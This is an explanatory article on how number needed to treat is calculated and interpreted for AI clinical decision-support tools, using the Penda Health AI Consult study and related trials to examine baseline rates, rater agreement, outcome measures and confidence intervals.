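# Number needed to treat for AI clinical decision support, and how per-visit effects become projections of errors averted per year

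## What the number needed to treat measures, and the clinic study used as the example

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a patient. Older systems use fixed rules to issue alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a test is overdue. Newer ones pass the clinician's notes to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and can comment on almost any visit.

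To measure how many errors an AI decision-support tool prevents, researchers compare the share of visits that contain an error between clinicians who have the tool and clinicians who don't. They often restate the difference as a number needed to treat (NNT), which here means the number of visits the tool must cover for one fewer visit to contain an error. Dividing a year's visits by the NNT gives a projection of the errors averted that year.

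AI Consult is one of the newer tools. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built it on a model from the AI company OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than colleagues without it, and projected that it would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 Penda visits a year. The projection comes from two error rates and a short calculation.

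### The arithmetic

The baseline error rate is the share of visits with an error when clinicians work without the tool. Three other quantities follow from it and from the error rate with the tool:

- absolute risk reduction = baseline error rate − error rate with the tool
- relative risk reduction = absolute risk reduction ÷ baseline error rate
- NNT = 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction = 1 ÷ (baseline error rate × relative risk reduction)

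Suppose clinicians make an error in 400 of every 1,000 visits without the tool and in 320 of every 1,000 with it. The baseline error rate is 40%, the absolute risk reduction is 8 percentage points, the relative risk reduction is 20% (8 ÷ 40), and the NNT is 12.5 visits (1 ÷ 0.08).

Suppose the tool also removes a fifth of the errors at a clinic where they are a tenth as common, cutting them from 40 to 32 in every 1,000 visits. The relative risk reduction is still 20%, but the absolute risk reduction falls to 0.8 percentage points and the NNT rises to 125. A vendor could truthfully advertise "20% fewer errors" to both clinics, even though the second would have to use the tool in ten times as many visits to avert one error.

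The NNT is an average, so not every batch of 12 or 13 visits will contain exactly one averted error. Of 100 visits at the first clinic, 60 would have been free of error anyway, 32 have an error even with the tool, and 8 are free of error because of the tool. This breakdown assumes the tool never causes an error. We can't check that from the NNT, because it depends only on the difference between the error totals with and without the tool. A tool that averted errors in 12 visits and led clinicians to make new ones in 4 others would give the same 8-point reduction and the same NNT. If a tool raises the overall error rate, the same division gives a number needed to harm.

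### Absolute and relative figures together

Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) introduced the NNT in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, then recommended it to practising doctors, arguing that a number of patients is easier to reason with than a difference between probabilities. Their example used pooled trials of blood-pressure drugs. Among patients with moderate hypertension, about 20% of those on placebo would have a stroke within five years, against 12% of those on the drugs. For mild hypertension, the rates were 1.5% and 0.9%. The relative reduction is 40% in both groups, so a doctor who saw only that number might treat both with equal vigour, but the NNT is 13 for moderate hypertension and 167 for mild.

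The relative figure misleads most when the outcome is rare, since halving a tiny risk gives only a tiny benefit. For this reason, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a set of guidelines for one type of trial, recommends reporting absolute effects alongside relative ones. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the general guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends the same for any yes-or-no outcome. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews of published trials have found that only 8% to 20% report both.

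The NNT cannot fully replace relative reductions. They tend to change less than absolute reductions when baseline risk changes, so they are easier to apply to a different group of patients. Even *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, which calls for routine reporting of NNTs in heart and kidney trials, keeps the relative reduction for population-wide guidelines. It also recommends estimating one patient's benefit by applying a suitable relative reduction to that patient's own baseline risk, as in the second form of the NNT formula above. This works only if the relative reduction holds at the new baseline, which has to be checked for each treatment.

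### When the treatment is software

An NNT is specific to the two treatments being compared. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* lists three other things that affect it: the baseline risk, the time frame and the choice of outcome. Moving from a drug to a decision-support tool changes the time frame, the outcome and who receives the treatment.

The NNT for a drug usually covers a period of years. Statins cut the risk of vascular events by about 20%, and Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, calculate that 500 people at low risk (1% over ten years) must take them for a decade to avert one event, compared with 25 people at high risk (20% over ten years). The NNT for decision support is measured in single visits. A child brought to the clinic three times in a month counts three times, and the tool can help each time. Because this NNT has no duration, it is very easy to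 scale up to a year of visits.

The event is also different, because an error in this literature is a judgement that a reviewing physician makes from the clinician's notes, whereas a stroke happens whether or not anyone reviews the file. In one case that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug for certain bacterial and parasitic infections, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea and no parasites in the stool sample. AI Consult raised a red alert because nothing in the record justified the drug, and the clinician took it off the prescription. A reviewer would probably count this as one treatment error averted, but the child may well have recovered at the same speed either way. A later randomised trial of the same tool found no significant difference in how patients fared over 14 days, so whether fewer judged errors mean less illness is an open question for AI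 Consult in particular.

The software doesn't treat patients directly; it advises clinicians, who can ignore it. In that later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Some of the refusals may have been wise, since the panel judged 4.2% of the alerts to be somewhat or plainly unsafe or inappropriate. The NNT counts every visit the tool covers, including those in which the clinician dismissed a good alert and those in which no alert appeared, so it already reflects uptake at the clinics in the study.

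Unlike a pill, advice can also change how a clinician handles later patients. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the software commented. If they are right, part of the effect measured by the NNT comes from learning, which clinicians would not yet have on their first day with the tool and would not immediately lose if it were switched off.

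### The 2025 AI Consult study

Most of the clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who in Kenya complete three years of training and a supervised internship and then handle the full range of primary care. They type their notes into an electronic record. Each time a clinician finishes one of the key fields (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis, the medications) and moves on, AI Consult sends the record so far, without the patient's identifying details, to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

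- Green means no concern and shows as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concern and shows as a bell, which the clinician may open or leave alone.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

The clinician always makes the decision. Penda learned the value of running the checks automatically from an earlier version, which gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits.

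Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Splitting the staff within each clinic kept differences between neighbourhoods from distorting the comparison. Some clinicians left Penda before the study started, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. For the 49, the model still checked their notes and logged its alerts, but nothing appeared on screen. One weakness of the design is that clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side. In the staff survey, one clinician mentioned a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool, and any such effect would make the measured difference too small.

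The rollout began on 30 January 2025 with an induction month, in which Penda trained clinicians and fixed faults. For example, responses were slow when many clinicians used the system at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The main period ran for seven weeks, from 1 March to 18 April. During this period, managers encouraged clinicians to act on the alerts through coaching, peer champions, and reports showing each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

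That campaign seems to have mattered a good deal. At the start, clinicians with the tool ended 35–40% of their visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as the group that could not see the alerts. Later the figure fell to 20%, against 40% in the other group. The relative reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the induction month, which was too small to tell apart from chance, to 12.7% in the main period. All the headline results come from the main period, when managers were pushing hard for clinicians to use the tool. An organisation that only installed the software would probably see results closer to the induction figures.

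OpenAI, which supplied the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and ten worked at Penda, which had developed AI Consult. But the physicians who judged the errors did not know which visits had involved AI Consult, or that the study was about such a tool.

A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits, about one in seven, on a five-point scale, and the two lowest scores counted as an error. The error rates therefore come from this sample, not from the roughly 40,000 visits cited in most descriptions of the study. The headline rates come from even fewer visits, because the sample covered both study periods and the headline rates cover only the main one, which had about 60% of the study's visits.

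Korom and colleagues give 39,849 visits in their abstract, but their tables show 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, which makes 39,579. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), gives 20,859 visits with the tool, which would produce the abstract's total, so someone evidently swapped two digits. The lower total also matches the number of visits left after the researchers took the 40,745 that were eligible and had the patient's consent and excluded 1,166 because clinicians from both groups had seen the patient. The mistake does not affect the error rates.

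The physicians judged four parts of each visit separately. History-taking covers the patient's account, vital signs and physical examination. Investigations are the tests. Diagnosis and treatment are what they sound like, with treatment including referrals and advice as well as prescriptions. These are the results for the main period:

| Error category | Relative risk reduction | NNT (visits) |
|---|---|---|
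| History-taking | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The tool removed a larger share of diagnostic errors than of treatment errors, yet it takes fewer visits to avert a treatment error because treatment errors were more common without the tool. Rearranging the NNT formula gives the baseline error rate as 1 ÷ (NNT × relative risk reduction), which is about 35% for diagnosis and about 57% for treatment. By the panel's standards, then, clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of their visits. The four rows cannot be added together to get the total number of visits in which the tool averted an error, since one visit can contain errors of several kinds.

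The panel also marked specific failings, and Korom and colleagues report the rates of these in both groups, so readers can check the formulas. Raters found inappropriate medication in 59.4% of visits without the tool and 52.3% with it, which gives a difference of 7.1 points, a relative reduction of 12%, and an NNT of 14.1. Inappropriate referrals fell from 1.6% of visits to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 51%. Judged by relative reduction, the tool looks more effective for referrals than for medication, but the NNT for referrals is much higher, at 124.

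The tool may have made at least one type of error more common. Raters found unjustified tests in 13.9% of visits without the tool and 15.8% with it, which would mean a number needed to harm of about 53. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Korom and colleagues don't calculate a number needed to harm. Still, a tool that prompts clinicians to order missing tests might plausibly prompt a few unnecessary ones too.

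The 13.9 for treatment errors is close to the 13 that Cook and Sackett found for strokes, but the treatments and outcomes differ. Preventing one stroke takes 13 patients on blood-pressure drugs for five years, or 65 patient-years of treatment. Avoiding one visit with a treatment error takes about 14 visits with AI Consult, if the 2025 effect holds. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's cost at four US cents per patient, or about 56 cents for those 14 visits. Staff time could cost more. In the 2025 study, the median visit took clinicians 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although Agweyu and colleagues later found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

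## Deciding what counts as an error and who judges it

No laboratory test can show whether a clinician made a treatment error. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, physicians scored the clinicians' notes, so every error rate and NNT in the study depends on those physicians' judgement and on which scores count as errors.

### The scoring scale

OpenAI selected the 108 raters. Most were family doctors, emergency physicians, general internists or paediatricians, and 29 were from Kenya. Korom and colleagues told them that the visits took place in Kenyan primary and urgent care, and described the clinics' resources. For each visit, a rater saw the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint, the clinician's note, the tests and their results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error, so the error rate depends on where raters put the boundary between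 2 and 3.

For treatment, giving a patient with a cold an antihistamine of little use when a saline spray would do scores a 3, which is not an error. Prescribing a broad antibiotic when a narrower one would be enough scores a 2, and prescribing any antibiotic without a reason in the documented findings scores a 1. Leaving out advice to the patient only lowers the score from 5 to 4, so it can't count as an error on its own.

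Missing tests lower the investigation score to 2 or 1, but unnecessary tests lower it no further than 3. A tool that prompts clinicians to order more tests can therefore reduce the investigation error rate even if many of the extra tests are pointless. With AI Consult, the share of visits missing a key test fell from 36.5% to 32.9%, which gives an NNT of 27.8 for investigations. That figure does not include the rise in unjustified tests, which, taken at face value, would cancel about half of the gain if both faults counted equally.

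The history-taking scale largely measures documentation. A note that omits the most important parts of the history, or important vital signs, scores a 2. A clinician who asked about fever but didn't write down the answer therefore gets the same score as one who never asked.

### How often two raters agreed

Korom and colleagues trained the raters by video call, held regular office hours for questions, and gave them model examples of every score, but agreement was modest. Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the 5,666 sampled visits, and one physician scored each of the rest. The two scores were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the category, compared with the 52% expected if both physicians picked scores at random. This measure also counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, although only the 2 is an error.

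Kappa is a stricter measure. It compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them reports an error:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa for whether an error was present was 0.26 for history-taking, 0.29 for investigations, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Researchers conventionally call these values "fair".

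For treatment, raters found an error in roughly 53% of visits across the two groups. Two raters who each flagged 53% of visits at random would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.22 corresponds to about 61% agreement. At that level, a second physician reading the same notes would find a treatment error about 63% of the time when the first had found one, and about 41% of the time when the first had found none.

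### What rater mistakes do to the NNT

Disagreement on this scale means that many individual verdicts are wrong, at least if we assume that each visit has a right answer. Whether that matters for the NNT depends on whether raters make the same mistakes in both groups. Two quantities describe a rater's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of visits with a real error that the rater flags. Specificity is the share of error-free visits that the rater passes, so 1 − specificity is the false-alarm rate. The error rate that raters report is then:

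reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without the tool, subtracting one group's reported rate from the other's cancels the constant part and leaves:

reported reduction = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true reduction

The factor in brackets is below 1 for any imperfect rater, so the reported reduction is too small and the NNT too large. Suppose raters have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the tool cuts the true error rate from 40% to 30%. The true NNT is 10, but raters would report a fall from 44% to 38%, which gives an NNT of about 17. They would also overstate the baseline error rate and report a relative reduction of 14% instead of 25%.

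Kappa gives a rough estimate of the factor in the Penda study. If two raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, a kappa of 0.22 at these error rates implies a factor of at least 0.47 (about the square root of kappa). The reported fall in treatment errors of 7.2 percentage points could then reflect a true fall of up to 15 points, which would mean an NNT of 6 or 7. But two physicians reading the same sparse note will probably make some of the same mistakes, which raises kappa without making them more accurate, so the factor could be lower than 0.47. The correction also assumes that raters err equally often in both groups.

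### Rare events

When an event is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, because nearly all the files a rater reads contain no event. If 1% of hospital deaths are preventable, and reviewers recognise all of these but wrongly label 5% of the others as preventable, they will report that about 6% are preventable.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer studied judgements of this kind in 2001, after the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had published a much-quoted estimate of deaths from medical error. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes how they had 14 internists review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US military veterans, producing 383 reviews. The reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report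 Estimates of Medical Errors*, these figures were similar to those of earlier studies, but the reviewers did not all agree with each other. Hayward and Hofer estimated a national toll of between 5,000 and 15,000 deaths, far below the Institute's estimate.

A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) objected that many doctors by then wanted the numbers to be low, and that the reviewers may have shared that wish. It also noted that the 6% was close to the 8% in the earlier study that Hayward and Hofer were questioning. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because two panels with similar false-alarm rates would report similar figures whatever the true rate.

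Later work found the same pattern. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each death for preventability from 0 to 100. The average rating was 5.7, but 80% of the ratings were zero, and almost all of the average came from the one rating in eight that was 10 or more. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging four reviewers raised it to 0.68. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* found no clear gain in precision from using a continuous scale instead of a few ordered categories, and advised researchers to work out how many reviewers they need for each file. To guard against false alarms, doctors in the English review described in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* consulted an expert reviewer about every death that seemed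 avoidable.

The Penda study had no such second look, and when two physicians rated the same visit, each rating got half the weight. This matters little for treatment errors, which are common, but more for the rarest errors. If raters wrongly flagged an inappropriate referral in one of every 200 visits that had none, false alarms would make up about a third of the 1.6% rate reported without the tool and more than half of the 0.8% rate reported with it.

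### When the tool changes the notes

The result that rater mistakes only make the NNT look worse doesn't hold if the tool changes the mistakes raters make. AI Consult comments on both documentation and decisions. In one case that Korom and colleagues reproduce, it raised a yellow alert because the note on a ten-month-old with loose stools didn't give the frequency and quantity of the stools. Penda also coached clinicians who had the tool to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, so that the alerts would come in time. In the week of 10 March 2025, the median note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 450 in the group without it. By the end of the study, the gap had narrowed, with medians of 600 and 490.

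Raters may fault a thin note even when the care was good, so a tool that makes notes fuller could lower the reported error rate without changing care. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of visits contain a real error with or without the tool, and that raters spot real errors equally well in both groups. Among the other 70%, raters wrongly flag 10% of visits without the tool but only 4% with it, because the notes are fuller. The reported error rate falls by 6% of 70%, or 4.2 percentage points, which gives an NNT of 24 for a tool that averts no errors.

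If the true rate of treatment errors were 40% in both groups, the false-alarm rate would have to be 12 points lower with the tool to produce the whole 7.2-point reduction. That is a lot to attribute to notes that were up to a third longer, although raters who disagree this often may well have false-alarm rates high enough to allow a drop that large. A smaller drop would explain part of the reduction. Fuller notes can also raise the measured error rate, since they give raters more material in which to find real mistakes.

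The main reply is that the raters did not know which notes came from clinicians with the tool. Blinding prevents them from favouring the tool on purpose, but longer notes could still influence their ratings. A better reply is that the improvements went beyond documentation. Raters also recorded inappropriate medication less often, and a probably incorrect main diagnosis in 23.2% of visits with the tool against 26.5% without it. The length of a note doesn't change which drug was prescribed, but it may affect whether raters judge the drug appropriate, because they look for a reason in the documented findings and a clinician who writes more may supply one.

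Judging whether a dose is wrong depends less on the narrative, since a rater can often check it against the patient's age, weight and diagnosis. Raters found wrong doses in 13.7% of visits without the tool and 14.1% with it. The history category, where documentation matters most, had the largest relative reduction, at 31.8%. Both results are what one would expect if fuller notes explained part of the effect on treatment and diagnosis, but neither proves it. AI Consult may simply be poor at catching wrong doses.

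### Language models as raters

Korom and colleagues also gave the rating form to two OpenAI language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which could score all the visits instead of a sample. The models mostly found larger effects than the physicians did:

| Relative reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
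| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

One explanation is that the models are more accurate raters. On treatment errors, their kappa with the physicians was about 0.34, compared with 0.22 between two physicians, and a more accurate rater dilutes a real effect less. Korom and colleagues raise the other explanation, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, so clinicians with the tool spent weeks adjusting their notes until it stopped flagging problems, and then other models from the same company graded those notes.

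The accuracy explanation fits treatment better than history-taking. For history-taking, the models agreed with physicians only slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (0.28 and 0.31 against 0.26), yet the effect measured from the models' ratings was about 15 points larger. The larger treatment effect based on GPT-4.1's ratings also depends on the analysis. In one of two analyses that accounted for similarities between visits handled by the same clinician, the relative reduction fell from 21.5% to 12.8%, almost the same as the physicians' figure. The models' ratings are therefore weak evidence that the physicians understated the effect.

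### Judges who had examined the patient

Testing whether better notes mean better care requires judging the care without relying on the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and usually work under a nurse or physician, but may be the main provider in rural or underserved areas. Each saw a patient and wrote a care plan, then could revise it after a language model commented on it. The researchers therefore had a plan from before the advice and one from after it for every patient.

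A physician then examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After the results came back, the physician graded both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. A software fault had kept the two plans in a fixed order during the first weeks, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the later ratings, which covered 450 patients.

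The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they reported that the tool had helped them provide better care. But the examining physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice lowered that by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The rate of missing or incorrect diagnoses did not change. The share of plans that lacked a needed medication fell by 2.5 points and the share that lacked needed instructions fell by 2.2 points, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

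For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had never met them also graded the plans. Two physicians graded each patient's plans, using the health workers' notes, the examining physician's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the examining physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently.

| Who judged | Patients | Original plans with any error | Change after AI advice | NNT at face value |
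|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading notes | 59 | 63% | −15.8 points | 6 |
| Physicians who had examined the patient | the same 59 | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) | 28 |
| Physicians who had examined the patient | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) | 111 |

For the same plans and patients, the NNT is 6 when the academic physicians judge the errors and 28 when the examining physicians do. Some of that gap may be chance, because there were only 59 patients. The data are compatible with a fall in the error rate of 7 to 24 percentage points as judged by the academic physicians, and with anything from a 13-point fall to a 6-point rise as judged by the examining physicians, so the two ranges overlap.

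Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the difference to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, based on a manual review. The AI's advice changed these patients' treatment plans, and the academic physicians gave more credit for the change than the examining physicians did. The academic physicians had more training and may have been better at weighing long-term risk, or the examining physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the extra treatment would achieve little. We can't tell from the ratings which group was right.

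Laboratory results provide a way to judge a plan that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Of the 575 patients whose malaria status could be established, 15 had the disease. Health workers planned malaria tests for 313 of the 575 before the AI's advice and 290 after it. Of the net 23 tests they dropped, 22 were for patients without malaria, which looks like a gain. The other was for a patient who had malaria. The AI had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating that patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

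After the advice, health workers planned more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, but hardly any of the extra tests were for patients who had the condition. They planned 24 more anaemia tests among patients whose status was known, and only one was for a patient with anaemia, which left 44 of the 49 anaemic patients without a planned test. Only one of the 14 additional tests for urinary infection was for an infected patient. Treatment didn't match the test results in 7.4% of cases before the advice, and the fall of 0.4 percentage points afterwards could easily be due to chance.

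The examining physicians were imperfect judges too. They ordered no test for 6 of the 15 patients with malaria and for 45 of the 49 with anaemia. They also graded whichever plan they read first more harshly, by 2.7 points on the any-error measure, three times the AI's measured effect. Among physicians who guessed which plan was assisted, 58% were right, and they tended to grade the plan they believed was assisted more leniently. Adjusting for these guesses cut the estimated benefit further, from 0.9 to 0.4 points. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the plans. It rated 96% of the original plans as risking short-term harm, compared with 52% for the physicians, but its grades showed no significant improvement either.

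The effect may have been small partly because of the advice itself. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor notes had misled the model, by replacing the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's. The model's suggestions about tests improved, but on average it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's.

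The Kano study shows that a panel reading notes can report a large improvement where the physicians who saw the patients report little or none. All of Penda's error rates come from such a panel. The study does not refute the Penda result, because the Kano health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers, received one round of advice on a finished plan, knew they were not responsible for the patient's treatment, and did not get weeks of coaching to act on alerts.

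### Errors that a later diagnosis confirms

In some fields, errors become apparent with time. A breast cancer that screening misses may be diagnosed before the next round, which doctors call an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these cancers in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read each image. In the other, AI software assigned each image to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Counting interval cancers doesn't require a panel to score notes, so note length can't affect the result.

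The NNT still depends heavily on the unit. Over two years, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Screening itself had found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Three NNTs follow from these numbers:

- Of the women with cancer, screening detected 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference is 6.7 points, so the NNT is 15 women with cancer.
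- Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so the NNT is about 700 women screened for one more cancer found.
- Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, so the NNT is about 4,800 women screened for one fewer interval cancer. This last difference was not statistically significant.

The second and third figures differ so much because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the other 65 would presumably not have caused symptoms within two years, and some may reflect chance differences between the groups. A press release could accurately give the benefit as either one in 15 or one in 4,800.

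The same change of unit affects AI Consult's NNT much less, because errors were so common in the visits studied. Its NNT for treatment errors is 13.9 if all visits are counted, and about 8 if only visits that would have contained a treatment error without the tool are counted.

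## Computing the number needed to treat and its uncertainty

For diagnostic errors, Korom and colleagues give a relative risk reduction of 16.0% and an NNT of 18.1 visits. They plot the two error rates behind these figures without printing them, but anyone who wants to put a margin of error on the NNT needs the rates. If we take the physicians' ratings at face value, the NNT formula, rearranged as before, gives both:

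- baseline error rate = 1 ÷ (18.1 × 0.160) = 34.5%
- error rate with the tool = 34.5% × (1 − 0.160) = 29.0%
- absolute risk reduction = 34.5% − 29.0% = 5.5 percentage points

These rates come from the NNT, so they can't confirm it. A regression model in the paper's appendix provides a separate check. It estimates a diagnostic error rate of 33.7% for a reference visit, in which a clinician without the tool sees a male, cash-paying patient of age zero at an average clinic. Age, sex and payment made almost no difference to diagnostic errors, so 33.7% should be close to the overall baseline.

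For treatment errors, the model's reference rate is 64.9%, compared with a baseline of 57%. Patient characteristics did matter here. The risk fell by about 0.4% with each year of age and was about 5% lower for women and for insured patients. Adjusting the reference rate to Penda's typical patients, who have a median age of about 21, lowers it to roughly 56%, close to the baseline.

The NNT of 18 for diagnosis covers more than wrong diagnoses, because raters could also give a low score for missing a second condition. If we count only probably incorrect main diagnoses, which fell from 26.5% to 23.2% of visits, the NNT is 30.

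### A confidence interval for the NNT

The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in diagnostic errors is 6.9% to 24.2%. Multiplying both ends by the baseline error rate gives absolute reductions of 2.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and dividing 1 by each gives NNTs of 42 and 12. The order reverses because a larger reduction means a smaller NNT. The NNT estimate of 18 is much closer to 12 than to 42, although the 5.5-point reduction it comes from is near the middle of its own interval.

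This shortcut keeps the baseline fixed at 34.5%, when the baseline is itself an estimate from a sample. A fuller calculation allows for chance in both error rates:

standard error of the difference = √[p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the error rates without and with the tool, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of rated visits. The widths of the published intervals imply about 1,500 rated visits without the tool and 1,650 with it in the main period. The standard error is then about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) for the reduction is 2.3 to 8.8 points, or an NNT of 11 to 44. Treating the baseline as fixed therefore made little difference.

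Statisticians call this the Wald method. In *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH*, a review of ten breast cancer trials, Buonaiuto, Mangiacotti and colleagues (2026) warn that it often produces intervals that are too narrow, and use a more careful alternative. The choice of method matters most for small samples and rare events, and matters little for errors that occur in a third of visits.

### When the tool may have had no effect

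During the induction month, before managers began pressing clinicians to act on the alerts, the relative reduction in treatment errors was 4.3%, with an interval from −3.0% to 11.1%. A negative reduction means more errors with the tool. At the same 57% baseline, the NNT is 41 at the estimate and 16 at the favourable end of the interval, while the unfavourable end gives a number needed to harm of 59.

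The interval around the NNT of 41 runs from an NNT of 16 up to infinity and then down to a number needed to harm of 59. It passes through infinity because it includes an effect of zero, and the NNT grows without limit as the effect approaches zero. A reduction of 1 percentage point gives an NNT of 100, and a reduction of 0.1 points gives 1,000. On the other side of zero, the number needed to harm starts at infinity and falls as the harm increases. Writing the result as "41 (16 to 59)" is wrong because it seems to include numbers needed to harm such as 30, which would mean more harm than the data suggest.

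In *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, Altman (1998) proposed a notation for risk reductions whose confidence interval includes zero. His example is a reduction of 10 percentage points with an interval from −5 to 25. Inverting these gives an NNT of 10 with an interval of "−20 to 4", which doesn't seem to contain 10. He suggested writing NNTB for the number needed to treat for one more patient to benefit and NNTH for one more to be harmed, with infinity between them, so the example becomes NNTB 10 (NNTH 20 to ∞ to NNTB 4). In this notation, the induction result is NNTB 41 (NNTH 59 to ∞ to NNTB 16).

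Some researchers had avoided the problem by giving no interval when a result was not statistically significant, but Altman objected that an interval is especially useful then. Others reported only one side of the interval. For example, a trial of two anti-nausea drugs gave an NNT of −12.5 with an interval from −3.7 to infinity. This left out the possibility that the apparently worse drug was better, with an NNTB as low as 9.1.

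People still make mistakes with this notation. For one trial, Buonaiuto and colleagues give an NNT of 13 with an interval of "−6 to ∞ to 66". This corresponds to a risk reduction of between −16.7 and 1.5 percentage points, which excludes the 7.7 points behind the NNT of 13, a mistake that would have been obvious if the interval had been given in percentage points. The minus sign is almost certainly on the wrong number, because moving it from the 6 to the 66 gives −1.5 to 16.7 points, with the estimate in the middle.

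### Visits by the same clinician

The calculations so far treat each visit as independent evidence, which overstates how much the study can tell us. A clinician who overprescribes antibiotics probably does so for one patient after another, so ten visits to that clinician carry less information than ten visits to ten clinicians. The within-clinician correlation measures this clustering. It is 0 if visits to the same clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same result. The design effect converts it into lost information:

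design effect = 1 + (visits per clinician − 1) × within-clinician correlation

Dividing the number of visits by the design effect gives the number of independent visits that would be equally informative. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

In the main period, physicians rated about 30 visits per clinician. With a correlation of 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 29 × 0.02 = 1.58. The roughly 3,150 rated visits would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones, and the interval would be 26% wider. With a correlation of 0.05, it would be 57% wider.

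Rating more visits by the same clinicians does little to narrow the confidence interval once each clinician has many rated visits. GPT-4.1's ratings of all visits in the main period, about 220 per clinician, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, with an interval of 19.4% to 23.7%. A regression that allowed for clustering by clinician put the reduction at 19.9%, with an interval of 11.3% to 27.6%, almost four times as wide. That widening implies a design effect of about 14 and a correlation of about 0.06 between the same clinician's visits.

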